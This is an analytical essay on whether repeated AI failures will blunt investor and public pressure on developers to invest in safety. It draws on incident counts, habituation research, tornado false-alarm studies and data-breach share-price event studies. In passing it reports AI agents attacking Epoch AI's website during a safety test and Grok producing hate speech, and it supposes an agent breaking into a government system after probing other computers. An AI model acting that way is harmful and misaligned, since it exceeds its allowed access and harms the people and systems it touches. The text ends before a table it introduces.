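# Will Repeated AI Failures Erode Market and Public Pressure for Safety?

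## How failures could push AI developers towards safety

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails in public, the company that built it may lose customers, investors, court cases or its freedom to operate. The risk of these losses gives AI developers an incentive to pay for safety before anything goes wrong. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether that incentive would last through repeated failures. Some expect small disasters to build support for stricter rules, while others expect people to get used to the disasters.

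### From a failure to a safer product

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, updated its chatbot Grok and relaxed the safety filters. Users of the social network X, where Grok answers posts, soon got it to produce antisemitic language, violent hate speech and praise for Adolf Hitler, and their screenshots spread within hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that critics blamed xAI's decision to weaken the filters, which they thought had made the harm predictable. It also reports that xAI removed the content, temporarily switched off Grok's text replies and acknowledged that the incident was severe.

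By this point, people had noticed a failure and blamed xAI, which was embarrassed and had its product partly out of service as a result. For this to lead to a safer product, xAI must also find prevention cheaper than the next scandal. A safeguard is worth buying for a developer if it costs less than the loss from an incident multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a scandal from 10% to 5%. The filter is worth buying only if a scandal would cost the company more than $20 million. If the public grows bored and the same scandal costs $10 million, the filter is no longer worth buying, although the victims suffer just as much.

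xAI probably never reached that last step. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news reports of AI harms, New Mexico sued Musk, xAI and X at the start of December 2026. The state alleged that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material and that the companies had ignored repeated warnings. These allegations are unproven and concern a different failure, but if true, they suggest that xAI had learned little from earlier scandals.

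Self-driving car companies have borne more of the consequences of their failures. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving and several states opened investigations. Its competitor Cruise left the market after an incident in October 2023. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of the 2018 response to the industry having only a few companies, which run identifiable fleets and need government permits to operate them.

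In other cases the sequence often stops early. In late October 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test that another firm was running. Epoch published an account of the attack, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, added it as incident 1828. Because Epoch could not verify which models were involved, its account names neither the models nor their developers, so readers do not know which developers to punish.

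Knowing who developed a system does not guarantee a response either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the database. Cases where one known organisation had both built and run the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a recorded response. The paper reports only five official acknowledgements from the companies responsible, none of which explained what the company would do differently. Companies may fix faults without saying so, and the database's editors started tagging responses only in 2023, but for most incidents there is no public sign that the last step happened.

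### Who applies the pressure

An AI incident is a publicly known event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Organisations that count incidents define them slightly differently. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for harm that has occurred, including breaches of legal rights such as copyright, and calls possible future harm a "hazard". Its hazard category is broad enough to include Musk's remarks, in interviews and podcasts, that AI could lead to human extinction, which it listed on 2 December 2026.

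Market pressure comes from a developer's business partners. After an incident, investors can sell their shares or demand a higher return, customers can leave or bargain harder, and insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. Public pressure comes from citizens and the institutions that act for them. Voters can reward politicians for restraining AI companies, regulators can fine a company or suspend its permit, and courts can award damages. The two overlap in practice, since an insurer who expects large court awards will charge for them in advance. Together they make up the incident-driven incentive, which is a developer's reason to invest in safety to avoid losing money, customers, trust or freedom to operate after a failure.

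Investors have less influence over AI developers than this list suggests. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its sample excludes private companies, yet OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Private companies have no publicly traded shares that could fall in price, so their investors have to apply pressure privately. The filings also don't show how much incidents cost. If a company did not disclose a risk that had led to an incident, the incident may have cost it nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost.

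### The habituation argument

People who fear an AI catastrophe sometimes hope that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster, will convince the public and governments in time. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, rejects this hope as a fantasy that support will come easily.

*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason why repetition could make matters worse. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In its account, the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology justifies the worry, society has learned to dismiss it. *Will there be warning shots?*, another page in the supplement, describes humanity's reaction to the warning signs so far as closer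 to no response than to a bad one.

Both pages argue from episodes and do not measure whether reactions have shrunk. Lemoine's alarm was also, on the supplement's own account, probably false. A robotaxi that hits a cyclist is a real harm, and people may learn to ignore false alarms without learning to ignore injuries. Extended from alarms to incidents, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI incidents become frequent. Steady or falling numbers of publicly known incidents would refute this.
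2. The response to each incident shrinks with repetition, which psychologists call habituation when neither tiredness nor failing senses explains it. Later incidents that provoke as strong a reaction as earlier ones of the same severity would refute this.
3. The total pressure on developers therefore falls or stops growing. Lawsuits, lost sales, insurance costs and new laws that keep mounting up, even while each single reaction gets smaller, would refute this.
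4. Developers relied on that pressure to invest in safety. Developers who kept up their safety spending after the pressure had eased would refute this, and so would evidence that the pressure had never moved them.

The total damage to developers can keep growing even if the reaction to each incident is weaker than the last. Suppose the first incident does 100 units of damage and each later one does 10% less than the one before. The total then approaches 1,000 but never passes it, however many incidents follow. But if the damage stops falling once it reaches 20 units, every further incident adds 20 more and the total grows without limit. So it matters a great deal whether reactions fade to nothing or settle at some lower level, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to fade to nothing.

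Markets also reward speed, which is another reason to doubt that developers relied on the pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended quick launches by saying that market forces compel them and that OpenAI would otherwise fall behind, The Independent reported. Fear for reputation may also be weak to begin with. In a survey that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 37% of business leaders in 2025 counted their organisation's reputation among the relevant risks of AI, down from 45% a year earlier. The share citing regulatory compliance was 63% in both years. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures reflect the companies that buy AI more than those that build it.

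### Are incidents becoming frequent?

Every public count of AI incidents has risen. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Booth (2026) noted in TIME that incident reports grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

The best guide for 2026 is the database's numbering, since each new case gets the next number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly report on the database, lists the numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton's February and August 2026 roundups cover two later quarters. The numbers for the remaining months can be worked out from the gaps between these lists, together with incident 1828 in mid-November.

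| Period | New incident numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The OECD searches more broadly, using software that scans the news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, a record at the time, when the six-month average was 326. Its running total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 19,565 in early December.

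In the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident of their own in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had any, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

Publicly known AI incidents have become frequent, but this gives the rest of the argument only limited support, because many incidents give nobody reason to blame a developer. Of the 148 cases in the August 2026 roundup, 76 fall under scams, influence operations, synthetic sexual imagery and other misuse of synthetic media, where the obvious culprit is usually the person who used the tool. Only 40 fall under chatbot harms, robots and vehicles, or AI agents and cybersecurity, and some of those also involve criminals.

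The other qualification is about what people get used to. Newspaper readers see more AI failures than before, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The growth in incidents also makes it harder to argue that total pressure is falling. The 2025 count was 55% above the 2024 count. If we take the counts at face value, the average response to an incident would have had to drop by more than 36% in a single year for total pressure to fall.

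### What the counts leave out

The number of reported AI incidents equals the amount of AI use multiplied by the rate of failures per use and the share of failures that somebody reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, compared an index of incidents with an index of use and found that use was growing substantially faster. This suggests that failures per use have probably fallen while total failures have risen. The comparison rests on three yearly data points, and the incident index counts attempts that companies blocked as well as real harms, so it supports little beyond the direction of the trend. Companies also have reputational reasons to hide failures, so the true failure rate inside businesses is unknown.

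Incident counts based on media coverage can be checked against firmer data in California, which requires every company testing self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly figures for self-driving cars. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match, and allowing for reporting delays raised it only to 0.199. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database's count stayed flat while its incidents per million miles fell slightly, though chance could explain the fall. The database alone was therefore almost useless for judging the safety of these cars.

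Much of the mismatch arises in how incidents get recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and pass it on. Whoever maintains the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database. Raising the share at a single filter from a half to three quarters would increase the count by 50%, with no change in the number of failures. New reporting duties could have that effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to the European Union's draft code of practice for AI developers, which commits signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities.

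Editors' choices also affect which cases are included. The August 2026 roundup contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton came across reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

These defects are serious for a regulator who wants to know whether AI is getting safer. They matter less for the habituation argument, because people can only get used to failures they hear about, and media reports are closer to that than a true failure rate would be. However, dramatic and novel cases are the most likely to be reported and counted, so the count already contains some of the response that supposedly fades. If journalists had lost interest faster than failures multiplied, the count would have fallen. Its rise is only weak evidence against a general loss of interest, because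 some of it comes from editors catching up on old stories.

### Why breaches, privacy and recalls serve as comparisons

The public has had only a few years to get used to AI incidents. Data breaches, privacy intrusions and product recalls have recurred for decades, and researchers have recorded how investors, users and consumers reacted. In each case, as in AI development, a company chooses whether to spend money to prevent a harm that falls largely on other people.

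Data breaches are all much the same, in that someone gets hold of records they should not have, but the worst AI incidents have been changing in kind. Trout and colleagues trace a path from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. An investor who has learned to ignore incidents like the first may still react to a death.

People who keep using an app that invades their privacy bear much of the harm themselves and can leave with some inconvenience, but AI often harms people who never chose to use it. Richards and colleagues found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public during ordinary civic life, such as walking down a street, while 35% harmed users. People who don't use a product can't press its developer by leaving, so they have to go through courts and governments.

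To recall a product, its maker must be able to get it back or repair it. Nobody can do that for the free programs that produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Abraham and colleagues point out that programmers had copied the code thousands of times before any authority could act. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is easier to withdraw than a physical product. xAI could switch off Grok's replies for everyone at once, without customers having to read a notice or return anything.

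## What habituation is and what looks like it

The habituation argument depends on the response to each AI incident shrinking with repetition. Responses can shrink for several reasons, only one of which psychologists call "habituation". These reasons lead to different predictions about the response to a worse failure.

### Habituation in the laboratory

A cat that hears a bell will often turn its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may start turning towards the bell again. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to show how researchers rule out simpler causes. The first relay in the cat's auditory system shows the same electrical activity as before, so the cat can still hear the bell. Its muscles aren't tired, since a different stimulus still makes it turn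 fully. The change must be in how its nervous system handles that particular sound.

In 1966 Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation that researchers had seen in various animals. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth feature, that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives a shortened version of the revised list.

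The response usually falls quickly at first and then levels off, either at zero or at a steady strength below where it started. Total pressure on developers can therefore keep growing even when habituation occurs.

Responses decline faster and further when a stimulus is frequent rather than rare, or weak rather than strong. They may not visibly decline if the stimulus is very strong. By these rules, people should soon get used to chatbots that make small mistakes every day, but hardly at all to a robotaxi killing someone once a year.

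However, Davis and Egger point out that both rules describe the response while the stimuli are still coming. When researchers later gave all their animals the same test, they found the opposite. Animals that had heard loud tones responded less than those that had heard quiet ones, and widely spaced tones had reduced the response more than rapid ones. A series of serious AI incidents, months apart, could therefore dull people's reactions more in the long run than a burst of trivial ones. In a 1969 experiment, Davis and Allan Wagner also raised the volume gradually. Their rats ended up startling less at the loudest tone than rats that had heard it at full volume all along. If AI failures get worse gradually, the public may likewise react less to the most serious ones than if they had been that serious from the start.

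When the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part. Over several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster each time. A year without AI scandals should therefore restore some of the public's capacity for alarm, but once scandals resume, that capacity should fade faster than it did the first time.

Habituation to one stimulus carries over only partly to similar ones. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can also depend on the setting in which the animal learned it. When the mouse makes the cat notice the bell again, the effect is called dishabituation, in which a new and usually strong stimulus brings back the response to the old one. Dishabituation also weakens with repetition, so a mouse that runs past every few minutes will stop making the cat notice the bell.

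Repetition can also strengthen a response, which is called sensitisation. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that the two processes develop independently and combine to produce the visible response. A reaction may therefore stay level over ten incidents despite considerable habituation, if sensitisation offsets it.

Most of this evidence comes from the reflexes of single animals. Public reaction to an AI incident involves millions of people and the editors who decide what they read, so the laboratory rules can only suggest what to look for. Lloyd and colleagues extend the rules from reflexes to behaviour that earns a reward. Their animals worked to switch on a light but soon lost interest, even though light can't fill an animal up as food does. Lloyd and colleagues propose that food, water and pain lose their effect much more slowly than light because they matter more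 for survival. By analogy, people who have lost a job or a relative to an AI failure should get used to such failures more slowly than people who only read about them.

### Other reasons for a smaller reaction

Davis and Egger note that researchers use "habituation" both for the decline they observe and for the process they think causes it. The same ambiguity can mislead people who write about AI. When a scandal gets less coverage than the last one, they may conclude that the public has become numb, though at least six other things could explain the drop.

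People may already know what to expect, so they learn little from one more failure (rational updating). They may be as angry as ever but see no way to change anything (resignation). After a series of false alarms, they may stop believing whoever raises them.

The issue-attention cycle is the idea that public interest in a problem rises and falls in a regular pattern. The economist Anthony Downs described it in 1972, when concern about pollution was high in the United States. In his account, experts know about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. At first people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly, but then they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and another issue takes over. Interest can fall this way after a single event, whereas habituation requires repeated ones.

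Downs thought that the agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm usually survive after public interest fades, and that the problem tends to get more attention than it did before its discovery. If AI follows the same course, developers could face more pressure after the public loses interest than they did before it became interested.

Near misses can lead people to underestimate a danger. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional spacecraft mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped disaster by luck. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, although all the managers had made the same decisions. In a related task, people who knew of earlier near misses took greater risks than people who did not. This could easily happen with AI, where many incidents end without serious harm. If an agent deletes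 a company's files just after someone happened to back them up, the company may become more confident than before, although only luck saved the files.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process inside organisations in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The design did not allow for any damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers repeatedly found some. As each flight came back safely, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Staff at an AI company could likewise stop seeing warning signs as warnings and become less careful, even if customers and regulators remained as demanding as ever.

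Each of these explanations comes with an observation that would separate it from habituation:

| Explanation | Why the reaction is smaller | What would separate it from habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | People already expected such failures | Their forecasts of further failures have risen, and they already act on them, for example by paying less for the product |
| Resignation | People see no way to change anything | They object as strongly as before when asked, and act once they have an easy way to do so |
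| Distrust after false alarms | People no longer believe the source | The reaction falls after alarms that proved wrong but not after ones that proved right |
| Issue-attention cycle | People have seen the cost of a solution, or moved on to another issue | Interest falls even when no further incidents occur |
| Near-miss learning | People take a lucky escape as proof of safety | The reaction falls after harmless incidents but not after harmful ones |
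| Normalisation of deviance | Staff have changed their idea of what is acceptable | Outsiders who see the same evidence are alarmed, and internal records show the limits moving |

Newspaper coverage alone can't provide most of these observations. Researchers would need to ask the same people, before and after an incident, about their expectations, anger and actions.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

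Distrust after false alarms matters to people who warn about AI, because they can't know which of their warnings will prove right. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the problem by telling volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock, cancelling it and then announcing another. Measures such as heart rate showed less fear the second time. But people who are less afraid in a laboratory won't necessarily ignore a warning at home.

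Tornado warnings provide better evidence about real decisions. The US National Weather Service warns people to take shelter when a tornado seems imminent, and about three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms. The proportion varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms take less notice.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so it does not show directly that they ignored them.

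For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 weather events, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had done. They estimate that in counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and the researchers themselves urge caution about the result.

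The people in this survey had hardly noticed the false alarms. On a scale from one to ten, 65% of them rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of their areas. The true share did not predict their ratings once the researchers had allowed for other factors. Since people can hardly lose trust over false alarms they don't remember, habituation to the sound of the siren, which doesn't require anyone to keep count, would fit this pattern better than distrust. So would some unmeasured difference between the counties.

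Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no false-alarm effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. In response to a survey question, 58% agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although people don't always do what they say they would.

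These two surveys' estimates point in opposite directions. If we extend Trainor and colleagues' estimate across the whole range, people in a county where every warning was false would have 86% lower odds of acting than people in a county where none was. Lim and colleagues' two corresponding estimates are 76% and 34% higher odds, though chance could explain both. The difference may arise because their respondents lived in counties where, on average, about 87% of warnings were false. If people's reactions had already levelled off, a few more false alarms would have made little difference. Lim and colleagues did not test this.

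Other research is just as divided. Trainor and colleagues report that studies of hurricanes and floods have mostly found no false-alarm effect. But *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service and weaker intentions to respond to future tornadoes. It found the same for tornadoes that arrived without a warning, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by warning less often.

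False alarms probably make people less responsive to later warnings in some circumstances, but the evidence doesn't show that this "cry wolf" effect is a general rule of human behaviour. The effect also has limited relevance to AI incidents, because most of them are real failures.

### Ten chatbot errors and a break-in

Suppose ten companies' chatbots give customers wrong information, one after another over a year. The press reports each case, and each gets a smaller reaction than the last. Then an AI agent breaks into a government computer system.

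If the public has habituated to chatbot errors, it should still react strongly to the break-in, which is more serious and different in kind. Suppose the first chatbot error produced 100 units of reaction and each later one produced 10% less than the one before, so that the tenth produced 39. Suppose also that the break-in would have produced 300 units if it had come first. If none of that decline carries over to the break-in, it still produces 300 units. If half carries over, it produces about 208, and if all of it does, 116. In all three cases, the reaction to the break-in is larger than the reaction to any of the chatbot errors.

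So a public outcry after the break-in would not rule out habituation. To measure how much the ten earlier errors had weakened the reaction, researchers would have to compare it with the reaction to a similar break-in somewhere without those errors. They could also measure the reaction the next time a chatbot gives a customer wrong information. If the break-in affected the public as the mouse affected the cat, the reaction to minor errors like this one will temporarily exceed 39 units.

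How people who update rationally react to the break-in depends on what they concluded from the ten errors. If they concluded only that chatbots make things up, they learn something new from the break-in and should react in full. If they had already concluded that AI companies release products they can't control, the break-in will surprise them less, but they should already have been avoiding those products or demanding stricter rules.

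Resigned people would be furious about the break-in but do nothing. They can't easily stop dealing with their government, so we would check whether they complain to their representatives or change how they vote.

Distrust should play little part, because the ten errors were real. If campaigners had called each error a sign of imminent disaster, people might dismiss their view of the break-in. But most would presumably still believe a government that admitted it had lost control of its own computers.

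If the issue-attention cycle is at work, when the break-in happens matters more than how many errors came before it. A break-in while the public is still enthusiastic about solving the problem could lead to new laws within months. Once the costs of solving it have become clear, the same break-in would get a few weeks of coverage, and much of the response would fall to whatever agencies had been set up during the earlier period of enthusiasm.

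With near-miss learning, people's reaction depends on the outcome. If the agent got in but took nothing, officials may say that their defences worked, and people who had seen ten harmless chatbot errors would be inclined to agree. If the agent published people's medical records, nobody could mistake the case for a near miss.

Normalisation of deviance would have occurred before the break-in. The developer's staff might have seen the agent probe other computers during tests and decided, after the first few times, that this was normal. That would have made the break-in more likely, even if the public was as alarmed as ever. Investigators would later find the earlier episodes in the company's records.

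A muted reaction to the break-in would be much better evidence for the habituation argument than a muted reaction to an eleventh chatbot error. Even then, researchers would need to show that people believed the break-in had happened, knew it had done harm, had some way to respond, and had not expected it.

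## How share prices react to first and repeated data breaches

Investors are the easiest group to check for habituation, because share prices show how they reacted to each piece of bad news. Researchers also have more than twenty years of data breaches to compare. Some have asked whether breaches move share prices less than they used to, and others whether a company's later breaches move its price less than its earlier ones.

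Either kind of decline would weaken the incentive to prevent breaches. If investors have lost interest in all breaches, even a company with a clean record can expect its first to have little effect on its share price. If they have lost interest only in repeated breaches at the same company, a first breach would still hurt the share price as much as before, so only companies that have already had one have less reason to prevent the next.

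### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with breaches. An event study estimates how much of the movement a breach caused, by comparing the share's actual daily returns (percentage changes in price) with the returns that its usual behaviour would predict. Schatz and Bashroush (2016), in *The impact of repeated data breach events on organisations’ market value*, used a common version of the method:

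1. Find the day when the news came out, which becomes day 0, and choose an event window around it. Schatz and Bashroush used the five trading days from day −2 to day 2. A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions, but it also lets in more unrelated news.
2. Choose a longer estimation window before the event and measure how the share usually moved with the market. Theirs ran from day −121 to day −3. Fitting a straight line to those days gives alpha (α), the share's return on a day when the market stands still, and beta (β), the number of percentage points the share tends to move when the market moves by one.
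3. Work out the expected return for each day of the event window: expected return = α + β × market return.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. The sum of the abnormal returns over the event window is the cumulative abnormal return (CAR).
5. Average the CARs of all the breaches and test whether chance could explain the result. The simplest test is t = average CAR ÷ (s ÷ √N), where s is the standard deviation of the CARs and N is the number of breaches. If breaches had no effect, a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction would turn up less than 5% of the time, and researchers usually call such a result significant.

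Suppose a share has an alpha of 0.02% and a beta of 1.2, and that news of a breach comes out on a day when the whole market is falling:

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.62% | +0.4% | −0.22% |
| 0 | −1.0% | −1.18% | −2.6% | −1.42% |
| 1 | +0.3% | +0.38% | +0.1% | −0.28% |

The CAR is −1.92%. If the company was worth $10 billion, the breach cost its shareholders about $192 million.

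One company's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) proves very little, because shares often move by several per cent in three days for no obvious reason. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 news reports of cyber-attacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average three-day CAR was −0.30%, with a standard deviation of 3.8%. Across 776 attacks, that gives a t-value of −2.2, which is statistically significant. If the sample had contained only 50 attacks, the same average and standard deviation would have given a t-value of about −0.6, too small to distinguish the average from zero.

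### Do shares fall at all?

Researchers have disagreed about whether data breaches lower share prices at all, and so about whether there is a reaction that could fade with repetition. In *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007) found no significant fall, even when they looked separately at different kinds of breaches, companies and periods.

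Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that attacked companies' shares fell by an average of 0.30% over three days. They multiplied this by the companies' average market value of $206 billion to estimate an average loss of $619 million per attack. That estimate is probably much too high, because a few very large companies raise the average value, and the shares of larger companies in the sample fell less than those of smaller ones.

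Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues argue in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* that most earlier researchers overstated how certain their results were. They narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average three-day cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was −0.74%. It was −0.78%, with an ordinary t-value of −2.4, for a subset of 126 incidents that they analysed with a method that allows for links between companies.

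They then made two corrections. The first allows for the extra volatility that bad news brings, because a test that assumes normal volatility will find significant results too easily if shares move more than usual after a breach. The second allows for shares that tend to move together, since 100 technology shares that rise and fall as a group do not provide 100 independent pieces of evidence. It divides the t-value by √(1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of shares and r is the average correlation between their unexplained returns. Maréchal and colleagues measured an average correlation of only 0.012, but with 100 shares even that would divide the t-value by about 1.5.

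After the correction for correlation, the t-value was −1.8. After a further correction for volatility, it was −1.0, well short of significance. The correction for correlation may be too strict here, because it matters most when several companies have bad news on the same day, and these incidents occurred over almost nine years. However, most of the shortfall from the significance threshold comes from the correction for volatility, which doesn't have this problem.

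The corrections make the estimate less certain but not smaller. The best guess is still a fall of about 0.8%, close to what other researchers have found, but the true figure could be zero or twice as large.

Maréchal and colleagues found a clearer effect for data breaches alone, excluding other incidents such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Data breaches lowered share prices by about 1.3%, or 1.2% in the smaller subset. The average loss was $1.9 billion but the median was $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

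This result comes from an ordinary regression without the two corrections, and data breaches were one of eleven categories they tested. If no category had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be almost an even chance of at least one result as strong as the 1.3% figure. But they had good reason to expect an effect from data breaches in particular. They say the first event study of cyber-attacks, from 2003, found a significant fall only when outsiders had obtained confidential data. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), however, found the largest falls after attacks that stopped a service from working.

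The fall may also continue long after the event window. According to *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026), a report from the shareholder advisory firm ISS, companies' shares underperformed by an average of almost 4.9% over the 250 trading days (about a year) after an incident. The average was more than 8% in finance and health care. If most of the loss takes a year to build up, a smaller fall in the first three days does not show that the total loss has shrunk. But other events can affect a company's share price over a year, and a company that neglects its security may be badly run in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the 4.9% the incident caused.

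### Has the reaction weakened across the market?

The main evidence that share prices came to react less to data breaches is from Gordon and colleagues. They compared breaches before and after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 and found that the later ones had significantly less effect on share prices. They think investors came to expect less damage because they kept reading about breaches that did no apparent serious harm to the companies involved.

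They suggest that breaches might really have become less costly, because companies may have become better at repairing the damage and customers may have become less likely to leave. Only the change in customers' behaviour would involve anyone getting used to breaches, and investors who noticed that change would have been right to react less.

It is also hard to know what changed in 2001. The dot-com bubble had recently burst, and the companies and attacks in the later period differed from those in the earlier one. A weaker average reaction could therefore reflect milder breaches or sturdier companies.

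Maréchal and colleagues looked for a similar decline in more recent data and found no pattern, but their test could easily have missed one. Their data averaged fewer than 20 incidents a year, so each year's figure has a margin of error of roughly two to four percentage points, several times the size of the reaction they were trying to track.

The yearly figures give little evidence for or against habituation, because the trend depends on which incidents are included. In the full set of 167 incidents, the yearly share-price reactions averaged about −1.0% for 2015–2018 and −1.1% for 2019–2022. In the subset of 126 incidents, the average shrank from −1.3% to −0.3%.

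Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found signs that share prices reacted more strongly to cyber-attacks over time. In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced a breach of 22.1 million records. The average three-day CAR was −0.01% for cyber-attacks before the announcement and −0.33% for those after it. They think investors took cyber-attacks more seriously because of the breach, which would be an example of sensitisation.

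But there were only 81 attacks in the earlier period, compared with 695 in the later one. The t-value they give for the −0.01% average is also too large for such a small figure, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint. Their results for the two days up to and including the news do not have this problem. Those averages were −0.12% for attacks before the announcement and −0.30% for attacks after it, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

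They also compared attacks before 2020 with those from 2020 onward, to see whether the COVID-19 pandemic had made a difference. The average reaction was −0.32% before 2020 and −0.26% from then on. They describe this as a weaker reaction after the pandemic began, but the difference is much smaller than the margin of error.

There is reasonable evidence that the share-price reaction to data breaches weakened around 2001, but no good evidence that it has weakened or strengthened since 2012. This pattern would appear if the reaction faded quickly at first and then levelled off, as a laboratory animal's response to a repeated stimulus does. It would also appear if there had been a one-off improvement in how companies recover from attacks.

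### Does a second breach cost a company less?

Researchers can best compare share price reactions to first and repeated breaches by following the same companies from one breach to the next, as Schatz and Bashroush did. They started with 1,490 breaches at businesses, listed in a public US database. They then removed companies that had only one breach, lacked a suitable share price or had other major news at the time, which left 25 companies with two breaches each.

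The average five-day CAR was −2.38% after the earlier breach and −0.16% after the later one. Much of the difference comes from the hotel company Wyndham, whose CAR was −22% after its breach in February 2009. Without Wyndham, the average for the earlier breaches was −1.55%.

Schatz and Bashroush compared how each company's share price reacted to an earlier and a later breach, using a test that ranks the differences by size so that one extreme company can't decide the result. The p-value was 0.074, meaning that if investors reacted alike to earlier and later breaches, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and Schatz and Bashroush called their evidence weak.

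Since the companies are the same in both groups, the gap can't be due to one group having larger or richer companies. But 18 of the 25 earlier breaches happened before 2010, compared with five of the later ones. If, between 2005 and 2013, investors across the market had become less worried about breaches, the second breach would have had a smaller effect even at companies whose investors had forgotten the first.

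Many of the earlier breaches also happened during or just before the financial crisis, when share prices were unusually volatile. Wyndham's 22% fall came in the middle of the crisis.

The time between breaches varied widely too. The fabric retailer Hancock had two breaches within four months, while the pharmacy chain CVS had two almost seven years apart. If investors' habituation fades between breaches, it should have been much stronger for Hancock, but a sample of 25 companies is too small to check this. The earlier breach also may not have been a company's first, because the database starts in 2005 and is incomplete.

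Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali had far more attacks to work with. Their average three-day CAR was −0.79% for the 192 attacks that were a company's first on record, and −0.14% for the 584 that were not. They tested whether each average differed from zero, and only the first-time average did. They did not test whether the two averages differed from each other, which is what matters here. The table adds rough p-values for that comparison and three others, calculated from their t-values:

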